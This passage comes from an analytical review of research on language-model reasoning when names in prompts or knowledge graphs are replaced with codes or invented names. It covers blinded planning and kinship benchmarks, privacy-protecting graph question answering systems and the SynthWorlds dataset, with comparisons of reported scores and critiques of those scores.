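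For misleading names, Tang and colleagues shuffled the family words. "Parent" became "brother", "female" became "male" and "mother" became "sister", so the rule for mothers now said that a male brother of y is y's sister. Shuffling is still a one-to-one renaming and preserves the correct answers, but memory now contradicts the prompt, as with the false triple about Sydney. These are the scores in per cent, again apparently for the first tree:

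| Version | Deduction: ChatGPT | Deduction: GPT-4 | Induction: ChatGPT | Induction: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True names | 71.8 | 90.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Codes | 53.7 | 67.6 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| Shuffled names | 48.9 | 73.4 | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Tang and colleagues' claim that shuffled names did worse than codes holds for ChatGPT's deduction but not for GPT-4's, where shuffled names scored 5.8 points higher. GPT-4's induction scores for the two differ by one rule out of 28. If words with the wrong meaning can beat codes, some of the damage from codes must come from something other than the loss of meaning. Perhaps "brother" and "sister" are easier to tell apart over a long prompt than r17 and r18.

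Misleading names do more harm when together they tell a plausible story of their own. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave models a table that replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, followed by a simple addition. In one problem, 34825 + 6071 turned into a request for the capital of France in one word. These are the shares of correct sums:

| Model | Random letters | Unrelated words | A question with a one-word answer |
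|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 90% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Random letters and unrelated words did hardly any harm. When the symbols formed a question, such as the one about France, GPT-4o got most of the sums wrong, though it never answered the question. Only R1 and o1, the two models trained to reason at length, sometimes answered it. The test is small, with five sums repeated ten times at each level, and all four models are now old.

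*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved between 5% and 47% of the renamed puzzles, depending on the new names. It did worst when the names suggested reversible pairs, such as planting and harvesting, or a consistent setting, such as a court case. It did better when the names made no sense together. Perhaps GPT-4 could handle the shuffled families because a male brother who is a sister doesn't suggest a coherent alternative that could mislead the model.

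### What reasoning models still lose

The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not do the long reasoning that newer models do before answering. Planning puzzles are the best way to see what has changed since, because researchers have tested many generations of models on the same ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 problems in which a model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The prompt gives all the rules by stating what each action requires and what it changes. In the blinded version, random strings replace the names of actions, properties and objects.

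| Model | Solved with names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, solved almost as many problems from random strings as the best conventional planning program did (234). It needed many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so some of the remaining loss may come from that limit.

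Hiding names still lowers accuracy substantially when models don't reason at length. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld puzzles, hiding a growing share of the action and property names. It solved 27 puzzles with every name visible, 19 with half of them hidden and 16 with all of them hidden. With so few puzzles, only the drop from 27 to 16 means much.

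The loss has almost disappeared on short logical arguments. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on syllogisms written with ordinary words and with meaningless symbols. GPT-5 gave both a correct verdict and a correct explanation in 93.4% of cases when the terms were single words. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), which describes the same kind of test, reports 92.2% for simple symbols and 90.2% for long random ones. Every verdict was right with the long symbols, but 25 of the 256 explanations were wrong.

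The closest modern counterpart to the family trees comes from Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*. He wrote 500 kinship problems twice, once in ordinary English and once with nonsense words for the relations, each with a definition such as "nuk(x, y) means x is a parent of y". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to reply at once, and when they had a budget of 512 tokens for reasoning first:

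| Model | At once: English | At once: nonsense words | With reasoning: English | With reasoning: nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

In one problem, Adam is married to Kevin and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is her son-in-law. All four models got this right in English. When nonsense words stood for marriage and parenthood, three models called Adam Iris's husband and the fourth called him her brother-in-law.

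A few hundred tokens of reasoning removed nearly all of the difference. But Pashby defines each word, so a model can translate the problem back into English and use the family rules it has already learned. The models translated even when he told them not to. His result shows that a strange label is no longer much of an obstacle by itself, but it leaves open whether a model can solve the problem without the rules it learned for the familiar label.

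*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses meaningless symbols for both relations and objects, as in "p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) hold", and the model must say whether a statement follows. Depth is the number of rules a proof must chain together. Four open models averaged 98% at depth 4, 84% at depth 8 and 70% at depth 10; guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models tested, scored 67% at depth 20, where a typical problem has 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts.

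The statements in Tang and colleagues' family trees need only one rule each, so current models should manage most of them from codes. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not test a version with names, so it is unclear how much names would help with the long proofs. All eight models date from February to April 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

The long proofs also show that a model can make unsupported claims even when it has no names to remember. GPT-5.5 tended to call provable statements unprovable, claiming that a fact was missing when it was in the prompt. At the greatest depth, it correctly rejected 84 statements that did not follow, but identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. A conventional Prolog program decides even the largest problems correctly in about half a second.

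These newer tests give the model either the rules or the meanings of the relations, but a knowledge graph often provides neither. A model will not recover a missing rule by reasoning longer unless it can guess from the pattern what the codes stand for.

Models can sometimes recognise a puzzle even when its names have been replaced with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of Corrêa and colleagues' eight kinds of puzzle, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. Recognition does not explain its good scores, because it lost seven problems in the four kinds it recognised and seven in the other four. QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld behind random strings, and then needed about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other renamings. In a graph, a model that worked out that r1 meant "mother" could use the rules it knows about mothers, and might apply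 them even where the graph's own rules differ.

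## Question answering over a graph with anonymous entities

Hiding relation names hurt performance on Tang and colleagues' family trees. In *Privacy-protected Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Ning, Xu and colleagues (2025) leave relation names visible and hide only entity names, to protect privacy. A hospital or company may want to use an outside language model to help answer questions about its graph without revealing whom the facts concern. Because the questions are in ordinary language, the system has to match their words to a graph whose entities appear only as codes, a problem that did not arise in LARK.

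### What the outside model sees

Ning and colleagues give the example "Where does Bronny live?" A typical system would retrieve the triple (Bronny, lives in, L.A.) and send it to the model. Ning and colleagues instead replace each entity's name with its Freebase machine identifier, a code such as m.02mjmr, and withhold its description and type. The model still receives the relations, which Ning and colleagues consider part of the graph's design and therefore of little risk to privacy.

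The names in the question also stay visible, so the outside model still receives a question about where Bronny lives, even if it never receives the answer. The experiments assume that some program has already linked these names to the right entities.

Ning and colleagues describe the identifiers as encrypted and meaningless, but Freebase's identifiers are public. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* that modern models have been trained on much of Freebase, so a model could have learned that m.02mjmr is Barack Obama. In *Ctrl-G*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use random codes for each session. Such codes would prevent a model from using memorized identifiers, but it could still work out who wrote *The Audacity of Hope*.

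### Why the search goes wrong

Many systems for this task let the model search the graph step by step. In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a program lists the relations of each entity in the question, and the model picks the most relevant ones. The program then fetches the entities those relations lead to, and the model picks among them by name. If the model judges that it has enough evidence, it answers. Otherwise the search continues from the new entities for up to three steps, after which the model answers from memory alone.

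Codes make it harder for a model to choose the right entities. One test question asks what the artist nominated for *The Audacity of Hope* has a degree in. Using Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o mini found the book's author, m.02mjmr, but then followed a link about award nominations to m.0nh4p7s. The code didn't show that this entity wasn't a subject of study. The search failed, and the model answered from memory, naming the rapper Common and a degree in communications. The correct answer was Obama's degree in political science.

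### Type labels and a path of types

Ning and colleagues' system, ARoG, gives the codes back some meaning by adding type labels. These are the two triples that answer the question, with the relation names shortened:

| With names | With codes | With type labels |
|---|---|---|
| (The Audacity of Hope, author, Barack Obama) | (The Audacity of Hope, author, m.02mjmr) | (The Audacity of Hope, author, m.02mjmr (person)) |
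| (Barack Obama, major field of study, Political Science) | (m.02mjmr, major field of study, m.062z7) | (m.02mjmr (person), major field of study, m.062z7 (academic discipline)) |

ARoG infers the labels from the relations. As in Think-on-Graph, the model first picks up to three relations for each entity in the question. Each relation leads to a group of entities, and ARoG picks one as representative. It collects that entity's other relations, keeps the five closest in meaning to the question, and has the model infer what kind of thing would have them. For example, an entity with a population and a time zone is labeled a "geographic location". The whole group gets the same label, which requires fewer calls to the model but will mislabel some entities if the group contains different kinds of things.

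The model also rewrites the question as a path of triples with a type beside each entity. For this question, it wrote that Common (artist) was nominated for *The Audacity of Hope* (work), and that Common (artist) has a degree in Communications (field of study).

ARoG then looks for labelled triples in the graph that resemble those in the path. A small language model turns each triple into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program keeps the three triples whose vectors are closest to those of the path. GPT-4o mini reads the triples found so far and either answers the question or the search continues from the new entities. In this example, it answered "m.062z7 (academic discipline)", and a lookup table on the user's side turned the code into Political Science.

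### Why a wrong name in the path does little harm

Ning and colleagues' main example is a question about the daughter of the artist who had *The Mrs. Carter Show World Tour*. The artist was Beyoncé, but the model wrote a path in which Nicki Minaj (artist) had the tour and has a daughter named Chiara Fattorini (person). ARoG still found the answer, although both names were wrong.

The path only has to resemble the right triples more than it resembles the others. The correct triple for the first step links a code labelled "artist" to the tour, so it matches the path in everything except the artist's name. The wrong name makes little difference to the ranking because the other triples don't contain it either. If the names were visible, a triple about one of Nicki Minaj's own tours might match the path better. In this step, blinding keeps the model's recall error from misdirecting the search.

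A wrong type or relation would probably do more damage. A path in which the tour had a daughter, or the artist was a company, would resemble the wrong triples.

### What the scores measure

Ning and colleagues tested ARoG on three sets of questions about Freebase. WebQSP asks mostly simple questions, CWQ asks questions that usually need at least two steps, and GrailQA asks about less familiar facts. They also made a filtered version of each set by removing every question that GPT-4o mini answered correctly without the graph when prompted to reason step by step. This left 535 of 1,639 questions in WebQSP, 449 of 1,000 in CWQ and 645 of 1,000 in GrailQA. The table shows Hits@1 with GPT-4o mini and with codes for the graph's entities:

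| Method | WebQSP: all | WebQSP: filtered | CWQ: all | CWQ: filtered | GrailQA: all | GrailQA: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, direct answer | 68.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 | 10.9 | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| No graph, step by step | 67.2 | 0.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 64.9 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 4.9 | 38.9 | 17.0 |
| ARoG | 74.7 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 36.3 | 78.7 | 71.8 |

The second row contains zeros because the filter removed every question that this method got right. The model still answered 13.8% of the filtered WebQSP questions correctly when it replied directly, so the zeros do not mean that it knew nothing about the remaining questions.

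The filter also puts Think-on-Graph at a disadvantage, because the system falls back on a step-by-step answer from memory when its search fails. On WebQSP, it answered about 1,064 questions correctly overall, including about 44 of those the filter kept, so it got roughly 1,020 of the 1,104 removed questions right, or 92%. With codes in place of names, Think-on-Graph was behaving much like a program that ignores the graph and always repeats the step-by-step answer, which would score 100% on the removed questions and 0% on the rest.

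The same calculation gives ARoG only 82% on the WebQSP questions that the model could answer from memory. On CWQ, it gives 79% for ARoG and 94% for Think-on-Graph. ARoG's large lead on the filtered questions therefore comes with a loss on the others, because it sometimes fails to find in the graph what the model already knew. (On GrailQA, ARoG is ahead on both kinds of question.)

A system can thus score 65% overall on WebQSP while hardly using the graph, which casts some doubt on earlier results. Sun and colleagues reported that Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT scored 76.2% with names visible, but ChatGPT scored 62.2% without a graph. However, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Generate-on-Graph* that about 70% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came directly from the paths it had explored, and fewer than 10% from combining those paths with the model's memory. The remaining fifth or so presumably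 came from memory alone.

Newer models make this problem worse because their training data contains more of the answers. Lin and colleagues asked models questions about films without giving them any documents. The questions were written in March 2024. Qwen2-72B, with training data up to June 2023, answered 24.4% correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with data up to mid-2024, answered 43.9% correctly. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning, but that could hardly explain the rise from 5.4% to 22.3% on questions about fast-changing facts.

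### How much do the type labels help?

Ning and colleagues also ran ARoG without its type labels, and then with the labels but without the path:

| Version | WebQSP: all | WebQSP: filtered | CWQ: all | CWQ: filtered | GrailQA: all | GrailQA: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ARoG | 74.7 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 36.3 | 78.7 | 71.8 |
| No type labels | 71.6 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 30.1 | 75.2 | 68.0 |
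| No path | 68.1 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 30.5 | 76.3 | 70.7 |

The type labels add a useful 3.8 to 6.2 points on the filtered questions, but this is a small part of ARoG's lead. Without them, ARoG still scores 52.7 on filtered WebQSP, against 8.2 for Think-on-Graph. With neither labels nor path, ARoG scores 72.6 over all GrailQA questions, against 38.9 for Think-on-Graph. The labels may not add more because Freebase's relation names, such as "book.written_work.author", already reveal many types.

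Most of ARoG's lead must come from other differences. Its prompts include an explanation that codes stand for entities, and worked examples with codes as answers. Ning and colleagues ran the older systems with their default settings and changed only the step that looks up names, so those systems' prompts presumably contained nothing about codes. ARoG also merges pairs of links that pass through Freebase's unnamed intermediate nodes. Xu and colleagues observed that Think-on-Graph tends to get lost at these nodes.

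Another experiment by Ning and colleagues supports this. Think-on-Graph's score held up when codes replaced names only during the search, but fell sharply when the codes appeared in the evidence for the final answer. Sun and colleagues had already found that Think-on-Graph scored almost as well on WebQSP when it chose entities at random (75.8%) as when it chose them by name (76.2%). Ning and colleagues did not compare ARoG with this random variant, which would have been a good baseline because it doesn't need entity names during the search.

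The path, by contrast, adds only 2.1 points on the filtered WebQSP questions but about 9 on those that the model could answer from memory. The model may write better paths for questions about subjects it knows. The prompt that produces the path also asks the model for its own answer. If ARoG returned that answer whenever its search failed, that would also explain the difference, but Ning and colleagues describe no such fallback.

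### Hiding more, or hiding less

Tan and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, hides more information than ARoG does. It can group relations under broader labels, round dates and numbers, and merge parts of the graph. As the share of hidden information rises from none to all, accuracy on CWQ falls from 67.5% to 59.2%. On GrailQA, accuracy peaks at 87.6% with 30% hidden and falls to 78.5% with everything hidden. Replacing entity names with codes and type labels has little effect, but grouping relations under broader labels lowers accuracy more than rounding dates and numbers does. This fits the evidence from the family trees, though here the model uses the relations mainly to navigate the graph.

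With GPT-4o mini as the outside model, Ctrl-G scores 84.3% on WebQSP, against 74.7% for ARoG. The comparison favours Ctrl-G because it also runs a second language model on the user's computer. This model receives the real names, explores the graph and checks the evidence. When Qwen3-32B runs locally in both roles, Ctrl-G sends nothing to an outside model and scores 68.0% on CWQ, compared with 72.0% when GPT-4 Turbo does the planning. For anyone who can run a model of that size, privacy may not be a strong reason to accept the errors caused by replacing names with codes.

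Another option is to hide only the riskiest names. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) describes a document retrieval system that scores each entity by how much its name would reveal and how much it helps retrieval, then hides those that reveal much and help little. The paper reports privacy similar to hiding every entity, with 9 to 60% better recall of relevant passages. The same scoring could work for a graph, but it would protect privacy without doing much to stop the model from answering from memory, because the most useful names are often the ones the model remembers most about.

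### Letting the model write only the database query

An outside model can also help without seeing any of the graph's facts. In *Ask Safely* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2025), the model receives only the graph's schema, which lists the kinds of entity and relation in the graph, and writes a database query. A local program runs the query and, as with KGVoyager, returns only stored facts, though the query may retrieve the wrong ones.

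Unlike ARoG, this system also hides names in the question. A local program replaces sensitive names with placeholders and changes other words to match the schema. For example, "Which film Will Smith and Martin Lawrence co-acted?" becomes a question about which MOVIE two placeholders co-STARRED_IN. The model writes a query containing the placeholders, and the program puts the names back before running it.

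Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot tested GPT-5 on 503 question patterns about films. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a manual check:

| Links to follow | Names visible | Names masked | Names masked, wording matched to schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.1 | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| Two | 97.7 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| Three | 92.7 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| All questions | 94.0 | 80.3 | 86.9 |

Masking doesn't lower scores on the simplest questions, but it lowers them by almost 20 points on the longest ones, even with matched wording. GPT-5 never had to recall a fact about a film, so the drop comes from losing the clues in names to what the question means. In one question about the director of films starring "Solo actors", the model took Solo for an actor when it was a film. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot report that masking made such mistakes more common. A placeholder that includes the entity's type,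 such as MOVIE_1, would prevent many of them. The program could easily supply the type because it has already looked up the name in the graph.

Matching the wording to the schema recovers nearly half of the overall loss, mostly by replacing "about" with "has_tags". The version with visible names did not use the matched wording, so the table probably understates the loss from masking alone.

The placeholders seem to have hidden the names fairly well. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to guess the hidden names from the schema and the masked question, it was never right and mostly offered famous names such as Tom Hanks and *The Matrix*. The method doesn't suit graphs whose schema is secret.

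### When the graph lacks the needed fact

Neither a database query nor ARoG can retrieve a fact that is missing from the graph. Xu and colleagues designed Generate-on-Graph to fill such gaps from the language model's memory, but blinding is meant to prevent the model from relying on that memory.

One of their example questions is what time zone Apple's headquarters are in. The graph places the headquarters in Cupertino but has no time zone for the city. The model identifies what information is still missing, searches the graph for it, and generates new triples if the search doesn't provide an answer. Given related triples such as (Cupertino, located in, California), it proposes (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time). It makes several attempts and then selects the triples it considers most likely to be accurate. Because the same model generates and checks the triples, the check can miss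 the model's factual errors.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues deleted triples needed for the answers, each with a set probability, along with any other direct link between the same two entities. These are the Hits@1 scores with the complete graph, with a 40% chance of deletion, and with no graph:

| Model | CWQ: complete | CWQ: 40% deleted | CWQ: no graph | WebQSP: complete | WebQSP: 40% deleted | WebQSP: no graph |
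|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 78.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 63.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 77.9 | 70.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 59.6 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 77.4 | 74.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 75.7 |

At 40% deletion, using the graph raises each model's score by 0.6 to 5.5 points over the model alone. At 80% deletion, GPT-3.5 scores 56.5 on WebQSP, lower than with no graph. In a separate test with Qwen-1.5 on CWQ at 40% deletion, removing the step that generates triples lowers the score only from 50.6 to 48.6.

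Some cases show more clearly what blinding would give up. When asked where the Appalachian Mountains run, the model found no triple placing them in North America, but it found three peaks in the range, including Bald Eagle Mountain, and could answer because it recognised the names. In another case, the graph search found that a television series was filmed in Montreal but didn't find the province, and the model supplied Quebec. It could not have done this if Montreal had been labelled e7.

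Memory also produced errors. The model gave Syracuse University's mascot as "Orangemen", a name for its teams, when the mascot is Otto the Orange. It also said the San Francisco Giants last won the World Series in 2012, rather than 2014, because a triple listed 2012 as the year their chief executive took over. The Giants did win in 2012, so the model's memory may have made the wrong date seem plausible. Leaving aside correct answers that the scoring had wrongly rejected, Xu and colleagues found that most errors were of the second kind, in which the evidence did not support the final answer.

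A model given identifiers instead of entity names can still infer some missing facts from patterns in the graph. If the graph lacks Cupertino's time zone but records that of another city in the same region, the model can reasonably guess that the two cities share a time zone, as long as the relation names are visible.

Hiding the names of a graph's entities does not reliably stop a model from answering from memory if the question contains a revealing name. In Ning and colleagues' test, one question was about the field of study of the person who wrote *The Audacity of Hope*. Generate-on-Graph received a code in place of his name but generated triples about Barack Obama and Harvard Law School, then gave the law school as its answer. Over all WebQSP questions, it scored 62.3% with codes, below the 68.6% that GPT-4o mini scored with no graph.

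*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) compared the triples that Generate-on-Graph adds from the model's memory with the original graph and found that only 3 to 14% matched. The matching was strict, so it probably rejected some true facts that used a different relation or wording. Most of the additions also made no difference, since 95 to 97% of correct answers did not depend on any added triple without textual support. This fits the small effect of the generating step in Xu and colleagues' own test.

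Kang and colleagues propose adding a triple only if a retrieved text supports it, and otherwise leaving the gap. Their system raises the share of matching triples to 15–21%, with no detectable loss in final-answer accuracy. It also rejects many true facts, because 76 to 96% of the correct additions had no supporting passage in the texts searched. Each accepted triple comes with its source, so a user can check it. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes a system that searches the web when the graph has a gap, and reports better results than Generate-on-Graph at every level of incompleteness tested.

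Searching for texts requires real names, but the outside model doesn't need to see them. A local program could search under the real name, check the new triple with a local model, and send it to the outside model with codes in place of names. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) proposes missing entities without using texts. It uses patterns learned from the graph and statistics about which relations each type of entity tends to have, neither of which depends on the entities' names. A language model then chooses among the candidates by meaning, so it would need at least type labels if codes replaced the names.

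## SynthWorlds: invented names in place of real ones

ARoG replaces an entity's name with a code, then adds a label to show what kind of thing the code stands for. An invented name can both hide the entity and suggest its type. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses such names to test language models on the same tasks in two versions of the same small world. Geoffrey Hinton keeps his name in one version and becomes Caleb Ardent in the other. No model has learned anything about Caleb Ardent, but the name still suggests a person.

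Invented names prevent a model from using what it remembers about particular entities. Each entity keeps its type, which a reader can often guess from the name, and the relations stay in plain words. The triple (Caleb Ardent, employer, University of Metrovale) still describes a person who works at a university, whereas (e1, r1, e2) doesn't show what the entities or the relation are. A model can also still use what it knows about parents and grandparents, which it could not do when Tang and colleagues hid the relation names in their family trees.

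### Building the two worlds

The facts come from Wikidata. A program starts from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, adds neighbouring entities over 11 rounds, and keeps a dense core in which every entity has at least 19 links. GPT-4o mini then invents a name for each named entity. It receives the entity's type but not its real name, because an imitation could give the original away. An imitation such as "Torioka", for example, would still sound like a Japanese city.

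Some names contain others. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, must become something like Altheon Metronis. The program finds such pairs in the graph and renames them in order, so the model can build each new name from the previous one. Common nouns such as "oxygen" stay as they are. Every date moves forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. Gu and colleagues leave out measurements such as heights, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify a mountain as Everest.

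Next, GPT-5-mini writes a short encyclopedia article about each entity, using the invented names. If it wrote about Austria under its real name, it might add facts about Vienna from memory. It then puts the real names and dates back, leaving the sentences otherwise unchanged. Finally, the same model is told that the names have been changed and tries to identify the real subject of each article with invented names. The program discards every article whose subject the model identifies.

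Each world has 6,290 documents and about 161,000 facts. (The paper gives 6,920 documents in one place, which must be a mistake. It also reports that the average page has 14.6 links and that 0.23% of all possible links exist. Dividing 14.6 by the 6,289 other pages gives 0.23%, but with 6,920 documents the result would be 0.21%.) Two researchers compared 798 facts with the articles and found no contradictions.

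### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as performance with real names minus performance on the same task with invented names. They first measure it on 1,200 pairs of questions. Each question requires combining facts from two to four documents. For example, one asks what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. One document gives the screenwriter, Harlan Ellison, and another gives the year, 1971.

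The models answered under four conditions. In the first, they had no documents. In one-step retrieval, a program searched once and put the best matches in the prompt. In repeated retrieval, the models alternated between searching and reasoning for up to ten rounds. In the reading condition, they received every document they needed. The table shows F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the expected answer. Each cell gives the score with real names, then with invented ones.

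| Model | No documents | One-step retrieval | Repeated retrieval | All needed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 | 88.1 / 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 75.4 / 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 30.7 / 18.4 | 66.4 / 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 38.3 / 23.6 | 73.6 / 82.8 |

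Without documents, GPT-5-mini scores 21.6 with real names and 0.2 with invented ones, a gap of 21.4 points. The near-zero score confirms that memory doesn't help in the invented world. Compared with no documents, one-step retrieval widens the gap to 25.4 points and repeated retrieval narrows it to 16.2. The other three models follow the same pattern.

The difference between two scores can mislead, however. Gu and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that one-step retrieval reinforces reliance on memory, but GPT-5-mini's invented-name score also rose from 1% to 49% of its real-name score, so its relative disadvantage shrank. A gap can also narrow because scores get worse. With repeated instead of one-step retrieval, gpt-oss-20b's gap fell from 20.8 to 12.3 points because its real-name score dropped by 10.3 points and its invented-name score by only 1.8.

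### Reading with every document supplied

The reading condition comes closest to the situation that blinding is meant for, because the answer follows from the supplied text. The model gets ten documents, including the two to four it needs, and the rest are irrelevant. All four models did better with invented names, by 2.0 points for GPT-5-mini, 4.9 for Gemini, 9.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 10.3 for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5-mini's gain could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals of its two scores overlap, but the other three gains are too large to be chance.

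So these models did not need to recognise the entities in order to combine facts about them. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names did harm by prompting the models to recall facts that interfered with the text. For example, their article on Mumbai places the city in the Kingdom of England from 1661 to 1668 and in the British Raj from 1858 to 1947, but never mentions India. A model asked which states the city has belonged to could easily add India, which is true but not supported by the article. In the invented version, the city is called Crescendo and lay first in Kytarathia and later in Lumeria, so a model has no remembered facts about it to add.

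Another of their questions uses "the winner of Matteucci Medal" to refer to the physicist Philipp Lenard. Many physicists have won that medal, so a model that has learned about other winners may pick the wrong one. In the invented world, the model has information only about the winners in the documents.

This explanation is plausible and agrees with the entailment tests, in which hiding names helped when a model's memory was misleading. But Gu and colleagues do not report what the wrong answers were, so readers cannot tell how many came from memory.

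As in the dialogue experiment, scoring by word overlap may account for part of the difference. For example, the expected answer for Daniel Bernoulli's employer is "Russian Academy of Sciences". A model might instead give the institution's earlier name, "St Petersburg Academy of Sciences", and get an F1 of only 67. An invented institution has no other name that a model could give.

Some of the real-name questions are also faulty. One of the six examples in the paper asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", an invented name left over from the conversion back to real names. The researchers checked 30 pairs of questions by hand and found them all satisfactory, so such faults are probably uncommon. They are unlikely to explain why gpt-oss-20b lost ten points with real names and GPT-5-mini only two, since both models answered the same questions.

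The prompt tells the model to analyse the passages but doesn't tell it to answer only from them. A clear instruction to keep to the supplied facts helped in Sheikhi and colleagues' dialogue experiment, and might remove some of the advantage of invented names here.

### A test with the opposite result

*MemoReason* also compares real and invented names with the document in the prompt, and finds that models do worse with invented names. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with ten invented versions of each article and 12 questions per article. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Among them, gpt-oss-20b lost 7.0 and gpt-oss-120b lost 8.0, although these two models gained the most from invented names in Gu and colleagues' reading condition.

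The scoring differs in a way that favours *MemoReason*. If an answer doesn't exactly match the expected one, a language model judges whether it means the same, so a model isn't penalised for using another name for a real institution. Its judgments matched people's in all 200 examples checked.

However, the invented documents in SynthWorlds change far more. They contain new numbers as well as new names, and each number is drawn separately within set limits, whereas Gu and colleagues shift every date by the same amount. Questions that needed neither arithmetic nor reasoning about time lost 7.4 to 15.7 points, while arithmetic questions lost 1.4 to 7.2, so harder arithmetic is not the main cause of the loss.

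How well known the subjects are may matter more. Models have probably seen the original introductions many times in training, and can use what they remember of the Apollo programme to confirm or correct their reading. Memory helps less with Gu and colleagues' questions, where models relying on it alone reach an F1 of only about 20. If so, the two results are consistent, because real names help when the model remembers the right answer and hurt when it remembers something else.

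The gpt-oss models also lost 7.0 and 7.8 points on questions whose answer the document states outright, so the loss is not confined to reasoning. When the correct answer was the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions. If unfamiliar names simply made a text harder to follow, scores on those questions should have fallen as much as on the rest. The difficulty seems to be mostly in producing an answer that the renaming has changed. Giving the original answer instead accounted for only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' errors on reasoning questions.

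*MemoReason* also tests documents in which only some of the entities are replaced. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Half-replaced documents contain false claims about entities that the model still recognises, such as a real astronaut on an invented mission. This is a reason to replace every name when blinding a text with invented names, and to check for any that the program missed.

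### Why retrieval got worse

The models Gu and colleagues tested read documents with invented names at least as well as those with real names, so difficulty in reading cannot explain why they did so much worse with invented names after one-step retrieval. They did worse partly because the search found fewer of the right documents. The first five results contained about 45% of the documents needed, compared with about 56% when the names were real.

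The search program, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to extract entities and facts from the documents and build an index, and an embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, to turn text into vectors. Gu and colleagues suspect that language models index documents less well in unfamiliar settings. But the results were almost identical whichever language model built the index (56.1% and 45.0% with GPT-5-mini, 56.1% and 45.1% with Gemini). The embedding model, which was the same in both set-ups, seems a likelier source of the loss.

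The question about *The City on the Edge of Forever*, for example, doesn't mention Harlan Ellison, whose article contains the answer. An embedding model that has learned to associate Ellison with that title may still place his article close to the question. The model has learned no such association between invented names, so when both names are replaced, the article with the answer is hard to find without first reading the episode's article.

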